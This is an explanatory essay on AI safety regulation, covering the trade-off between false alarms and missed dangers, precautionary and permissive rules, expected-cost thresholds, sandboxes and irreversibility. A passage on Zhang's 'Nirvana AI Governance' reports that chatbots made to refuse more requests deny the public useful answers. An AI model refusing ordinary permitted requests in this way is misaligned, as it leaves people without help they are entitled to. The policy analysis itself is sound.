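# Who pays for false alarms and missed dangers in AI safety policy

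## The two errors, the two kinds of rule and the four groups affected

AI safety policy is the laws and official decisions meant to keep dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) systems from doing serious harm. Policymakers usually have to act before anyone knows which systems are dangerous, so any rule they adopt will restrict some systems that would have done no harm and allow some that go on to do harm. Statisticians and environmental regulators have studied both kinds of error for decades, and much of the vocabulary of AI policy comes from them. The two errors differ in how much harm they do and in whom they affect.

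In an invented case, a developer has trained a new language model and asks a national authority to clear it for release. In a few of the authority's many test runs, the model found working attacks on old software of the kind that runs water-treatment plants. The testers disagree about whether a criminal without training could repeat this. The authority can allow or block the release, and the model, if released, either would or would not lead to serious harm, so there are four possible outcomes.

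| | The model would do no serious harm | The model would do serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| The authority blocks it | False alarm | Prevented harm |
| The authority allows it | Harmless release | Missed danger |

A false alarm (in statistics, a false positive or type I error) occurs when a rule restricts or burdens a system that would have done no serious harm. A missed danger (a false negative or type II error) occurs when a rule lets through a system that goes on to do serious harm. The type numbers come from hypothesis testing, which starts with a null hypothesis, a default claim that stands until the evidence counts against it. Here the null hypothesis is "this system is safe". Blocking a system rejects that claim, which is a type I error if the system is safe. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) uses the labels this way for AI. Some writers reverse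 them, particularly on drug approval, where a trial starts with the hypothesis that the drug does nothing, so approving a useless drug is the type I error. The meaning of the numbered terms in a policy paper therefore depends on which null hypothesis its author has in mind.

Taking safety as the null hypothesis carries its own risk, because failing to reject a hypothesis does not prove it. The European Environment Agency has warned that people call a study "negative" when it finds no statistically significant hazard, and that readers may then take it as evidence that no hazard exists. Similarly, fifty test runs of a model without a working attack are only weak evidence that a patient attacker would fail in five thousand.

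The false alarm rate also depends on whether false alarms are counted against all harmless things or against everything flagged. *Risk Management and Precaution* (Hrudey and Leiss, 2003) sets out the standard measures for hazards in general. Sensitivity is the share of true hazards that the evidence flags, specificity is the share of harmless things that it clears, and positive predictive value is the share of flagged things that really are hazards. Suppose an authority screens 1,000 models, 20 of them dangerous, using a test with 90 per cent sensitivity and 95 per cent specificity. It blocks 18 dangerous models and misses 2. It also blocks 49 of the 980 harmless ones, so 49 of its 67 blocks, nearly three in four, are false alarms. When dangerous models are rare, as here, a trade association can often truthfully complain that most blocks hit harmless models, even though the authority can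 truthfully reply that it clears the great majority of harmless models.

Talbot Page gave an early analysis of the two errors in environmental regulation in 1978. According to the National Academies' *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management*, Page argued that regulators should balance the expected losses from both errors rather than try to avoid only one. This requires knowing how much loss each error would cause and how probable each is. Page thought that environmental risks typically combine modest benefits with catastrophic harm, and concluded that "at least a reasonable doubt" about safety should often be enough to treat a substance as hazardous. The examples were food colourings and fluorocarbon propellants, which people can easily give up or replace.

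A capable AI model fits only half of that pattern, because the harm might be catastrophic but the benefits are not obviously modest. Blocking a model can also create dangers. In the invented case, engineers might have used the model to find and repair the flaws in the water plants before a criminal found them. The National Academies say that leaning towards caution protects people only if missed dangers do far more harm than false alarms, restrictions do not use up resources that would do more good elsewhere, and removing the suspected hazard does not create significant new risks. In AI policy, people often disagree about whether these conditions hold.

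### Three complaints under one name

Critics of regulation use "false alarm" for at least three different things. The simplest is a restriction on something harmless. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner count a case only if an authority took regulatory action against a suspected risk and later science showed with "high confidence", which they put at 67 per cent or more, that the risk was not there. Food irradiation meets these conditions. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stopped granting new approvals for it in the late 1960s and resumed only in the 1980s, after a 1981 World Health Organization review found irradiated food safe to eat. Hansen and Tickner apply their conclusion only to consumers, because they found no comparable evidence about the safety of workers.

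Other restrictions turn out to be unneeded although they were reasonable on the evidence available. In 1977 US regulators required a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats. They could not have known then that the mechanism appears not to operate in humans, which scientists learned only later. The swine flu programme of 1976 was a mass vaccination rather than a restriction, but it shows the same problem with more serious harm. A new strain that resembled the 1918 influenza had infected soldiers in New Jersey, and President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population. About 40 million people received the vaccine. The epidemic never came, but by mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease, including six deaths. The syndrome was markedly more common among the vaccinated.

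Hansen and Tickner decline to call Ford's decision an over-reaction, given what scientists then believed about influenza cycles. They are more critical of the process, because the minutes record no real discussion of one adviser's proposal to make the vaccine and store it until a clearer signal appeared. Policymakers can therefore have defensible reasons to act on a warning and still overlook a less drastic precaution.

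Saccharin and swine flu turned out to be false alarms, and people bore the consequences whether or not the officials had reasoned well. The difference between a bad outcome and bad reasoning matters when someone assigns blame or rewrites the rule. Whether a decision is justified can also change over time. The FDA's withdrawal of permission for irradiated bacon in 1968 was sensible because animal studies had found adverse effects, but the hesitation became harder to defend as evidence of safety built up. A restriction with a fixed review date is less likely to stay in force after the reasons for it are gone.

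The remaining complaint is about rules that are too heavy for something that did need some control. In the late 1970s US regulators considered banning nitrites in cured meat because nitrites can form carcinogens in the body. But nitrites also prevent botulism, and no single substitute did everything they did. The Department of Agriculture instead required producers to use less nitrite and add ingredients that block the harmful reaction. Residual nitrite eventually fell to a fifth of its earlier level with no loss of protection. A ban would have been far too heavy, but it would not have been a "false alarm", because the risk was real. Such a mistake should be measured by the gap between the burden imposed and the burden needed.

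Page's either/or scheme does not account for that gap. The National Academies observe that most hazards and most controls come in degrees, and that a standard set slightly too high or too low does society little net harm, because the extra expense on one side largely offsets the saving on the other. They add that this may not hold for biotechnology or climate change. AI models are probably exceptions too in some respects, since copies can spread beyond anyone's control. But the argument seems sound for ordinary duties, such as a testing requirement that runs a month too long.

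### Harm that never happened

An authority sees only the results of the choice it made. If it allows a dangerous model, people will be harmed, and investigators can sometimes trace the harm to the release. If it blocks a model, nothing happens whether the model was dangerous or harmless, so the two outcomes in the top row of the table leave the same record. A successful restriction can therefore look like a false alarm, and the better it works, the less visible evidence there is for keeping it.

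Hansen and Tickner offer the best evidence that people do make this mistake. They collected 88 cases that critics had described as needless regulation and checked each against later science. About a third turned out to be real risks, including acid rain and ozone depletion. Critics had dismissed acid rain as little or no threat to American forests, but a federal assessment in 1996 found damage to high-altitude spruce and fir. The science was still unsettled for another third. Some of the rest were scares that no regulator had acted on, such as the supposed link between the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism. Only four cases met the strict definition of needless regulation: irradiation, saccharin, swine flu and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize against a crop disease.

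Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the study had counted many uncertain risks as real, for example by treating deliberately pessimistic regulatory assumptions as true values and disputed statistical associations as proven causes. Such criteria can classify a harmless thing as a "real risk" and so hide false alarms. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but maintain that genuine false alarms are few.

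The study shows only that a published complaint of over-regulation is weak evidence of a false alarm. It cannot show how common false alarms are, because it covers only 88 cases that somebody wrote about, most of them drawn from a handful of works. If a rule discourages a product before anyone builds it, there are no users to miss it and nobody writes a complaint. The benefits lost to a false alarm can therefore be as invisible as the harm that a good restriction prevents, so neither side can settle the argument by pointing to a year with no visible losses.

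One partial remedy is a regulatory sandbox, in which an authority allows a firm to test a product on real users for a limited time and on a limited scale. Both learn how serious the consequences of errors would be. Kaivanto favours sandboxes for specific applications of AI but considers them ill-suited to general-purpose models, which have too many possible uses for anyone to identify those consequences credibly in advance.

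### Who has to prove what

When the evidence stays uncertain, the outcome depends on the kind of rule. A precautionary rule restricts a system until someone shows that it is safe, while a permissive rule allows a system until someone shows that it does harm. In the invented case, the testers disagree, so a precautionary rule would keep the model off the market and a permissive rule would allow its release.

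The best-known statement of precaution is milder than this. Under Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty ..." to put off cost-effective measures. Kaivanto calls this the weak form and points out that it leaves open who bears the burden of proof. A government could follow it and still require the authority to justify every block, so it is compatible with either kind of rule.

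The strong form dates from January 1998, when 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and environmental activists met at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin. Their statement, in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), puts the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public". It also drops the Rio conditions that the damage must be serious or irreversible and the measures cost-effective. The participants objected that existing policy gave new products the benefit of the doubt and left victims to prove afterwards what had harmed them. Some advocates go further, and Kaivanto cites a 2002 formulation that would forbid a risky activity "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur". Read literally, this requires certainty, which is a higher standard than any criminal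 court applies, and no general-purpose model could meet it.

European industry answered with the innovation principle. *Better Framework for Innovation* (2015), a joint statement by BusinessEurope and two other business groups, says that whenever EU institutions consider a policy or regulation, its "impact on innovation should be fully assessed and addressed". The idea came from the European Risk Forum, and twelve chief executives proposed its formal adoption. The World Economic Forum's *Does Europe dare to innovate?* (2014) gives an earlier, narrower version, which covered only precautionary legislation and still put precaution first where the danger is real. It describes the European Risk Forum as an expert-led think tank, while Corporate Europe Observatory's *Innovation principle trap* (2018) calls it a lobby platform for chemical, tobacco and fossil fuel companies that want as little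 regulation of their products as possible.

Whatever the motive, the wording can be read in two ways. "Assessing" the impact on innovation means measuring the harm done by false alarms, which any careful regulator should do anyway. But fully "addressing" that impact could mean preventing all such harm, which would put innovation ahead of safety. The choice of reading matters for AI because, as Kaivanto records, the European Commission committed in 2018 to applying the principle to new AI rules.

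Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, states the permissive position more directly in *Permissionless Innovation* (2016). He uses the title phrase for the view that trying out new technologies and business models "should generally be permitted by default", and that the burden of proof rests on those who want to restrict it. He argues mainly that people discover most faults, and most remedies, by using a technology, so a rule that forbids trial and error also prevents the discovery of safer designs. Such a rule can also miss dangers, since regulators cannot list harms that nobody has foreseen.

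Thierer allows exceptions. His essay *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Technology Liberation Front, 2022) accepts the strictest controls where potential harms are, among other things, highly probable, irreversible or catastrophic, and gives autonomous weapons as an example. Few advocates of precaution, for their part, want to license low-risk software such as spelling checkers. The remaining dispute is over models like the one in the invented case, whose harm might be catastrophic but has never occurred. Thierer would require critics to prove the danger through risk analysis. A supporter of the Wingspread statement would reply that some harms can't be proved until the disaster happens. The argument for learning from mistakes is persuasive when they are small and reversible, but it weakens as they grow.

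Kaivanto argues that the weak forms of the two principles can be reconciled, since a regulator applying either one would weigh the consequences of both errors. The strong forms cannot be reconciled, because each treats one value as something that must never be traded for another. Herbosch, in *Beyond the False Dichotomy*, doubts that lawmakers must pick a side. He compares the EU's AI Act, a comprehensive law with strict duties, with a proposed ten-year ban on the enforcement of state AI laws in the United States, which the House passed in May 2025 and the Senate struck out by 99 votes to 1. In his view, each approach risks covering too much or too little. He prefers narrow duties, such as good documentation, attached to existing law. This view has some merit, because a better test can reduce both errors, while a stricter pass mark on the same test reduces missed dangers but increases false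 alarms. Documentation may improve the evidence, but an authority must still decide what to do while the evidence remains poor.

### The instruments and the people they reach

Lawmakers can put these ideas into effect with four main instruments. A compute threshold applies legal duties to models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP. A transparency duty requires developers to publish or report information such as test results, safety plans and serious incidents. Licensing forbids an activity, such as releasing a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time), until an authority approves it. Liability lets people who have been harmed claim compensation from those responsible. Licensing is the most precautionary of the four and liability the most permissive, while the other two can serve either approach.

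False alarms and missed dangers affect four groups, three of which are incumbents, entrants and open-weight developers. Incumbents are established developers with large revenue and their own legal and safety staff. Entrants are new or small firms that build models or products to compete with them. An entrant may lose its only product to a false alarm, while an incumbent may lose one of many. Open-weight developers publish their models' trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify the models. The developer cannot recall copies once they have spread, which makes a missed danger much harder to correct. These groups overlap because both entrants and incumbents may publish their weights.

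The public is the largest and most varied group. It includes users, who lose a useful tool when there is a false alarm, and bystanders, who may never have used the model but drink from a water supply that an attacker disrupts with it. It also includes people abroad. Under the Rio Declaration, states are responsible for ensuring that activities under their control do not damage the environment of other states, and they should warn and consult neighbours whom such activities might harm. Those clauses deal with the environment, but decisions about AI can also affect people in other countries. The authority in the invented case answers to its own government, but an attacker could use the model against a water plant on another continent, and engineers there would also lose the model's help if the authority blocked it.

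## How much worse a missed danger must be to justify restriction

Talbot Page advised regulators to balance the expected losses from the two errors, and in the simplest case this takes a few lines of algebra. Let A be the cost of a false alarm, M the cost of a missed danger, and p the probability that a particular model is dangerous. If the authority blocks the model, society loses A whenever the model is harmless, so the expected cost of blocking is (1 − p) × A. If the authority allows it, the expected cost is p × M. Blocking is the better choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × A, which rearranges to:

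p > A / (A + M)

If a false alarm and a missed danger are equally bad, the authority should block only models that are more likely than not to be dangerous. If a missed danger is a hundred times as bad as a false alarm, a probability of danger just under 1 per cent is enough to justify a block. The same rule gives how much worse a missed danger must be than a false alarm to justify a block at any given probability.

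| Probability that the model is dangerous | A missed danger must cost more than |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 1 false alarm |
| 20 per cent | 4 false alarms |
| 10 per cent | 9 false alarms |
| 1 per cent | 99 false alarms |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 false alarms |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 999,999 false alarms |

Price (2023) makes the same point without algebra in *Big Bang, Low Bar*. The worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He complains that even well-qualified commentators on AI overlook this. Calling a disaster unlikely is not enough to justify ignoring it, because the argument also depends on how bad the disaster would be. But the rule also limits precaution, since a 1 per cent chance of a harm fifty times as bad as a false alarm does not justify a block.

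A is how much worse off society is if the authority blocks a harmless model than if it allows it, and M is how much worse off society is if the authority allows a dangerous model than if it blocks it. Any good that a dangerous model does alongside the harm therefore reduces M. Both costs cover everyone the decision affects, and a decider who bears only part of them will prefer a different threshold. The rule treats a $200bn loss as exactly a hundred times as bad as a $2bn loss. A society that fears very large losses more than that would restrict sooner.

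### Deciding with an imperfect test

An authority rarely knows p, but it has test results and can use signal detection theory, a branch of statistics, to decide how to use them. Suppose a test gives each model a score. Dangerous models score higher on average than harmless ones, but the two ranges overlap. The measure d′ ("d-prime") is the gap between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. If d′ is 0, the scores do not distinguish the groups. If it is 1, a dangerous model picked at random outscores a random harmless one about 76 per cent of the time, and if it is 2, about 92 per cent.

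The authority has to choose a cutoff and block every model that scores above it. Each score has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common that score is among dangerous models than among harmless ones. Multiplying the odds of danger before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. The basic rule says to block when the odds of danger, p / (1 − p), exceed A/M. If π is the share of all models that are dangerous, the best cutoff is therefore the score at which:

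likelihood ratio = ((1 − π) / π) × (A / M)

In an invented example, an authority tests 1,000 models, of which 10 are dangerous. A false alarm costs $2bn and a missed danger $200bn. Scores for the safe and dangerous models follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions with the same spread, and their averages are one standard deviation apart (d′ = 1). There are 99 safe models for each dangerous one, and a false alarm costs 0.01 times as much as a missed danger, so the likelihood ratio at the best cutoff is 99 × 0.01, or 0.99. This puts the cutoff almost halfway between the two averages. The table compares it with some alternatives.

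| Policy | Harmless models blocked | Dangerous models caught | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block none | 0 | 0 | $2,000bn |
| Block all | 990 | 10 | $1,980bn |
| Best cutoff, d′ = 1 | about 309 | about 7 | about $1,228bn |
| Cutoff with a 5 per cent false alarm rate, d′ = 1 | about 50 | fewer than 3 | about $1,580bn |
| Best cutoff, d′ = 2 | about 158 | more than 8 | about $631bn |

When d′ is 1, the best rule blocks about 316 models, and about 98 per cent of those blocks are false alarms. The rule still leads to far smaller total losses than blocking no models or blocking all of them. A high proportion of false alarms therefore does not prove that a rule is too strict. To prove that, a critic would have to show that the authority has overestimated M, underestimated A or ignored a better test.

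Raising d′ from 1 to 2 roughly halves both the number of harmless models blocked and the number of dangerous models missed, and saves about $597bn. The authority in this example could spend almost $600m per model on better testing before the testing cost more than it saved.

The 5 per cent row reflects a scientific convention. Researchers often accept a 5 per cent chance of a false positive whatever the consequences. In the example, this convention lets through more than seven of the ten dangerous models. Kaivanto describes the precautionary principle as a "patch" for this mismatch between scientists' habits and policymakers' needs. He argues that nobody would need the principle if scientists reported probabilities and policymakers combined them with the harm each error would do.

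### Red, amber and green

Kaivanto uses the same cutoff to work out when an authority should act without waiting for better evidence. The right-hand side of the formula above is the expected cost ratio, which is the cost ratio A/M adjusted for how rare dangerous models are. When the expected cost ratio is close to zero, the best cutoff is so low that almost every model would score above it. The authority then has no reason to wait, because it would block the model whatever the test showed. This is the red light, which Kaivanto identifies with the weak form of the precautionary principle. When the ratio is very large, hardly any model would reach the cutoff, and the authority should give a green light, as the weak innovation principle recommends. In the amber zone between the two, he advises the authority to wait and monitor.

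As long as the costs are finite, the best cutoff never blocks everything or allows everything. Kaivanto therefore counts a case as red when the best error rates come within a small distance of blocking everything, and green when they come that close to allowing everything. His illustrations use a distance of 0.004. In the invented example with d′ at 1, the light is green if a missed danger costs less than about $8.5bn and red if it costs more than about $4.6 trillion, so at $200bn it is amber. With d′ at 2, the amber zone widens to between about $130m and $290 trillion, because a good test is worth consulting even when one error is vastly worse than the other. Kaivanto stresses that a credible threat of serious damage does not by itself justify a red light.

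In the amber zone, the authority should follow the evidence, but the AI model has to be either on or off the market while the evidence comes in. Kaivanto's analysis therefore does not settle the dispute between precautionary and permissive rules for the cases where testing matters most.

If d′ is 0, the amber zone disappears. Every score has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the authority should block everything if the expected cost ratio is below 1 and allow everything if it is above 1. In the invented example the expected cost ratio is 0.99, so the authority should block all 1,000 models. With nine dangerous models instead of ten, it would be about 1.1 and the authority should allow them all, so without a useful test, a tiny disagreement about the facts can reverse the policy.

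Kaivanto suggests that this helps explain political polarisation. People who do not trust the science, or the institutions that apply it, will treat d′ as zero. Among them, those who put the expected cost ratio a little above 1 will demand the removal of all restrictions on AI, while those who put it a little below 1 will want to shut AI development down. Neither group needs to hold extreme values. Supporters of the strong principles, who refuse any trade-off, in effect give one error an infinite cost, and no test result could change their minds.

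The costs also depend on what the authority proposes to do. A permanent ban, a six-month delay and a release limited to certain uses each have their own A and M, so it makes no sense to ask whether precaution is justified in general. Kaivanto would assess each measure separately and choose the one with the highest net benefit, including administrative costs. He admits that opposing interest groups would contest nearly every number. The model is more useful for showing what they disagree about than for deciding whether a measure is justified.

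### Sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox lowers the cost of a missed danger by limiting the number of users and the length of the trial. Suppose that a trial caps the harm at $1bn and that refusing a trial to a harmless product costs $20m. The authority should then permit trials of products that are up to about 2 per cent likely to be dangerous. With the costs in the invented example, it would refuse a full release even at about 1 per cent. In Kaivanto's terms, the limits keep the product in the amber zone while the trial improves d′ and gives the regulator and the firm better estimates of A and M.

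Financial regulators developed the regulatory sandbox. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau started a forerunner in 2012, and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority popularized the term with the sandbox it opened in 2016. By 2020 the World Bank had counted 73 financial technology sandboxes in 57 countries, with trials that usually last six months. In May 2024 Britain's medicines regulator opened AI Airlock, a sandbox for AI used as a medical device in the National Health Service. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required each member state to have at least one AI sandbox running by August 2026 and allowed firms to use successful tests as proof that they comply with the law.

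These schemes work because the regulator knows roughly what the product is for. A device that reads scans can miss a tumour or report one that is not there, and doctors can estimate how much harm each error does. Nobody can do this for every use of a general-purpose model, which is why Kaivanto would keep such models out of sandboxes. Careless users will misapply them, and malicious ones will look for uses the developer never intended or combine them with other tools. Models can also act on any system connected to the internet, and people can run some of them on their own computers in any country.

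This objection is sound for a sandbox that aims to certify a model for every later use. It seems weaker against a limited release to vetted users, which can cap the harm even if nobody can list the ways it might arise. The objection also applies outside sandboxes. If nobody can estimate A and M for a general-purpose model, nobody can calculate the best cutoff for its full release either, and the authority has to use rough ranges.

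### Waiting before a step that cannot be undone

The analysis so far assumes that the authority decides only once. Often it can decide again later, which favours caution if one of the choices is irreversible. Kaivanto takes the standard example, wilderness land, from a 1974 analysis by Arrow and Fisher. A government that preserves the land can still build on it later, but once it builds, it cannot get the wilderness back. If it expects to learn more about the land's value, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, called option value. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, applies this to risk regulation. He says regulators should pay for an "option" to prevent a harm later if the harm is irreversible and they do not know its size or likelihood.

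A delay has this value only under certain conditions. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how companies should adopt AI, notes that firms should generally want more than a positive expected return before they make an irreversible investment, but that a postponed decision is a true option only if the downside is limited and there will be a real decision to make later. By that standard, an authority that blocks a model without planning tests or setting a review date gains very little from the delay.

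*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how irreversibility affects the adoption of a technology that can spread through the whole economy. A planner decides when each sector should switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, in which case some of the sectors that have adopted it cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes a future one less likely. The planner should switch a sector once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss, which is greater when a disaster is more probable and reversal is harder. The planner is not especially averse to large losses, so all the caution comes from irreversibility and the chance to learn.

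In their illustration, there is a 20 per cent chance that a disaster will ever happen, and if one does, it comes after 20 years on average. The damage is between one and five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors that have switched cannot go back. The planner's estimate of the risk falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3 per cent after 40. The old technology improves by 2 per cent a year. Full adoption of the new one takes about 40 years if it improves by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 per cent. A faster-growing technology deserves more caution here because the damage grows with its power, and because a short delay loses little of the large future benefit.

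These dates are illustrations, not forecasts. The two technologies start out equally productive, so delay loses no output at first, and Acemoglu and Lensman set the probability of disaster by doubling a survey estimate of existential risk. If the damage is smaller than a sector's output, faster growth speeds up adoption. They also find that having no rules is worse than a kind of sandbox, in which sectors with little potential for harm adopt the technology freely and the others wait until it has a safer record. A sandbox avoids the need to list every use of a model, but it would not stop a criminal who ignores the rules and uses a model to attack a water plant.

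The case for waiting depends most on how people learn about harm. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, knowledge improves with time even if nobody uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that harms appear only in real use and that wider use reveals them sooner, so people learn nothing about harms by delaying use.

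A numerical version of Gans's model shows how much the two assumptions matter. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, does damage of 10 in each if it is harmful, and the second period counts for 0.9 as much as the first. Without any learning, society should adopt the technology only if the probability of harm, p, is below 10 per cent. If use reveals the harm and society can then stop, full adoption has a positive expected value when 1 − 10p + 0.9(1 − p) is above zero, or when p is below about 17 per cent. A trial can be worth an expected loss in the first period because society learns from it whether the technology is harmful. If adoption is irreversible, immediate full adoption is best only when p is below about 5.5 per cent. In Gans's model, it is best to start with partial adoption when p is somewhat above that, and not to adopt when p is higher still.

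Both kinds of learning occur with AI. Laboratory tests can show whether a model finds attacks on old software, as in the water-plant case, but they show much less about how millions of people will depend on the model. Waiting is therefore more valuable for dangers that testers know how to look for. Irreversibility is a reason for caution only if the harm is harder to undo than the loss from delay, and lost benefits can be irreversible too. For example, a patient who dies before a drug is approved cannot benefit from it later. Acemoglu and Lensman's model cannot capture this loss, because it treats the public as a single household that can enjoy the benefits later.

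### Harm that grows while regulators wait

Waiting can also mean leaving a model on the market until the evidence improves, and the harm may multiply in the meantime. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) argue that AI resembles other complex systems in which small failures can set off large ones. For instance, a power cut can disable the internet, which then causes more power cuts. A defect in one general-purpose model can likewise appear in every product built on it.

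Early AI regulation has been compared to closing borders in a pandemic, which works best before the disease has spread, when officials know least about it. The case for a strong intervention can weaken as the evidence improves, because by then the intervention no longer works. Suppose the harm starts at $1bn and doubles every month. It reaches $8bn after three months and $64bn after six, so to justify the delay, those three extra months of study would have to produce information worth at least $56bn.

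The argument is strong where harm does spread this way, as it might if attackers copied a working method from one another. But Kolt and colleagues argue mainly by analogy, and nobody can infer how fast AI harms would grow from how fast a virus spreads. They accept that systems with few connections to others probably pose less severe risks. A regulator who wants to act early for this reason should at least be able to describe how the harm would spread.

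### Risks on the other side

Early restriction can also cause harm. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, gives the best-known version of this objection. He calls the weak form of the precautionary principle unobjectionable and attacks only the strong form, which requires regulation of any plausible risk, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He argues that the strong form forbids every course of action, including inaction, because there are risks on all sides. Slow drug approval protects people from bad medicines but also deprives them of good ones. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal.

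Sunstein's most detailed example is arsenic in American drinking water. A proposal to cut the permitted level from 50 to 10 parts per billion would have cost over $200m a year. It might have saved more than 100 lives a year, or as few as six. The expense could also cause deaths, because poorer people are less healthy. Estimates of how much regulatory spending leads to one death ranged from $7m to $50m, so on the lowest estimate the stricter limit could cause nearly 30 deaths a year. Higher water bills could also drive people to private wells with more arsenic in them. Sunstein does not endorse any of these estimates, and the link between regulatory spending and deaths is disputed. He only needs the link to be plausible, because the strong principle counts any plausible risk.

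The same problem arises when an authority withholds an AI model that could help defenders. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) includes these losses in a formal model of open-weight release. It subtracts a yearly loss and the harm that builds up before release from the value of a delay. It also distinguishes between defenders who get early access, those who find a substitute later, and those who have nothing. In the water-plant case, a block would do the most damage if attackers already had a similar tool and the plant's engineers did not. Giving the engineers early access would reduce that damage without a general release.

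Zhang (2025), in *Nirvana AI Governance*, accuses some AI policymakers of expecting a "free lunch", meaning they count the harms of AI but not those of their own rules. His example is China's 2023 measures on generative AI, which he reads as demanding zero risk. He argues that developers respond to this unattainable standard by making chatbots refuse more requests, so the public loses useful answers. He doesn't measure that loss, but the mechanism is plausible.

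Sunstein's objection defeats a rule that considers only one set of risks, but it does much less damage to the expected-cost rule, which can include both. Kaivanto shows that any new hazard a restriction creates raises the cost of a false alarm and reduces the advantage of blocking a dangerous model, so A goes up and M goes down. His example is the replacement of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Some of the substitutes proved toxic to laboratory animals or made refrigeration more expensive in poor countries, and some added to global warming. These drawbacks weakened the case for the phase-out but did not decide it, because the damage to the ozone layer still had to be weighed against them.

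Sunstein himself has defended extra precautions against the worst cases. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), he argues that a special principle can correct for two mistakes: people sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe, and politicians put off measures whose costs come now and whose benefits come much later.

### Very large losses and disputed probabilities

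If the possible loss is human extinction, the expected-cost rule seems to require restriction at almost any probability. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue on this basis that international law already obliges states to regulate AI. They accept that scientists disagree about whether the threat exists, but consider the risk above zero and the loss irreversible. They add that AI is harder to contain than nuclear weapons, because it is software that anyone with enough computing power can run.

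A probability above zero does not justify restriction unless the loss is infinite. If a missed danger is a million times as bad as a false alarm, the authority should still allow a model whose chance of causing it is below about one in a million. Treating the loss as infinite removes this threshold, but it also removes any reason to test models, since no result could justify a release. It would also require a ban on any other technology that could conceivably lead to extinction. The same argument can also count against restriction, because a capable model might help prevent a pandemic or another catastrophe. If both errors could cause infinite loss, the ratio between their losses has no meaning. Very large but finite losses are therefore a better basis for precaution, and anyone who relies on them has to defend an estimate of the probability that the model will cause the danger.

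Published estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are high. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects several. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, put the probability that AI "turns out catastrophic" at 20 per cent in 2023, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has given 10 to 25 per cent for a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation. In a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences, 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. At a probability of 10 per cent, a missed danger would need to be only nine times as bad as a false alarm to justify restriction.

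But these numbers concern the future of AI as a whole. An authority deciding whether to block one model needs the probability that the model would cause a disaster that blocking it would prevent. That probability may be far lower, especially if other developers are about to release something similar. The estimates also come from personal judgement, since nobody has a record of past cases to count. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, rejects the recent forecasts of doom and argues that talk of existential risk mainly distracts people from the concentration of computing power in a few companies. That would be a reason to distrust company leaders who make such forecasts, but forecasts that serve their interests could still be true.

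Some writers conclude that nobody can assign a probability and that policymakers should instead follow the maximin rule, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In *'We simply do not know'*, Sunstein examines this proposal, using AI as one example. Drawing on the philosopher John Rawls, he says maximin makes sense when the probabilities are unknown, some options could end in outcomes that people can hardly accept, and people care little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees. AI may meet the first two conditions, but Sunstein doubts the third, since removing every worst case would also remove "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety. A society that faced many possible catastrophes could also spend everything on the first few and have nothing left for more likely harms.

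Sunstein thinks that complete ignorance is rare and that regulators can often give a range for a probability even if they cannot choose a number within it. The expected-cost rule can then settle some cases without a precise estimate. Suppose experts agree only that a model is between 1 and 5 per cent likely to cause a disaster. If the disaster would be more than 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the authority should block the model whatever the true probability within that range. If it would be less than 19 times as bad, the authority should allow it. The dispute about the probability affects the decision only between those ratios. In the hardest cases, where the probability of a real catastrophe is unknown and it would be unwise to wait and learn, Sunstein considers strong protective measures reasonable and accepts that some of them will prove unnecessary.

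## Who decides, who pays and who profits

The best cutoff in the 1,000-model example came from counting all the losses from both kinds of error, no matter who bears them. Few real decision-makers do this. Regulators and developers each bear only part of the loss from a mistake, and other people bear the rest. Some people also gain from a rule whether or not it prevents any harm.

Economists use the word incidence for the division of a cost among those who finally bear it. The payer named in a law may lose very little, because it can pass the cost on. Suppose a law requires AI developers to monitor for misuse, which adds $1 a month to the cost of serving each customer. In a competitive market, the share of a small cost that customers pay through higher prices is:

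customers' share = supply elasticity / (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

An elasticity is the percentage by which the quantity supplied or demanded changes when the price changes by 1 per cent. If developers can easily move their computers to other work (an elasticity of 2) and customers are reluctant to give up the product (an elasticity of 0.5), customers pay 80 cents of each dollar of the cost. If customers can easily do without the product, developers pay most of the cost.

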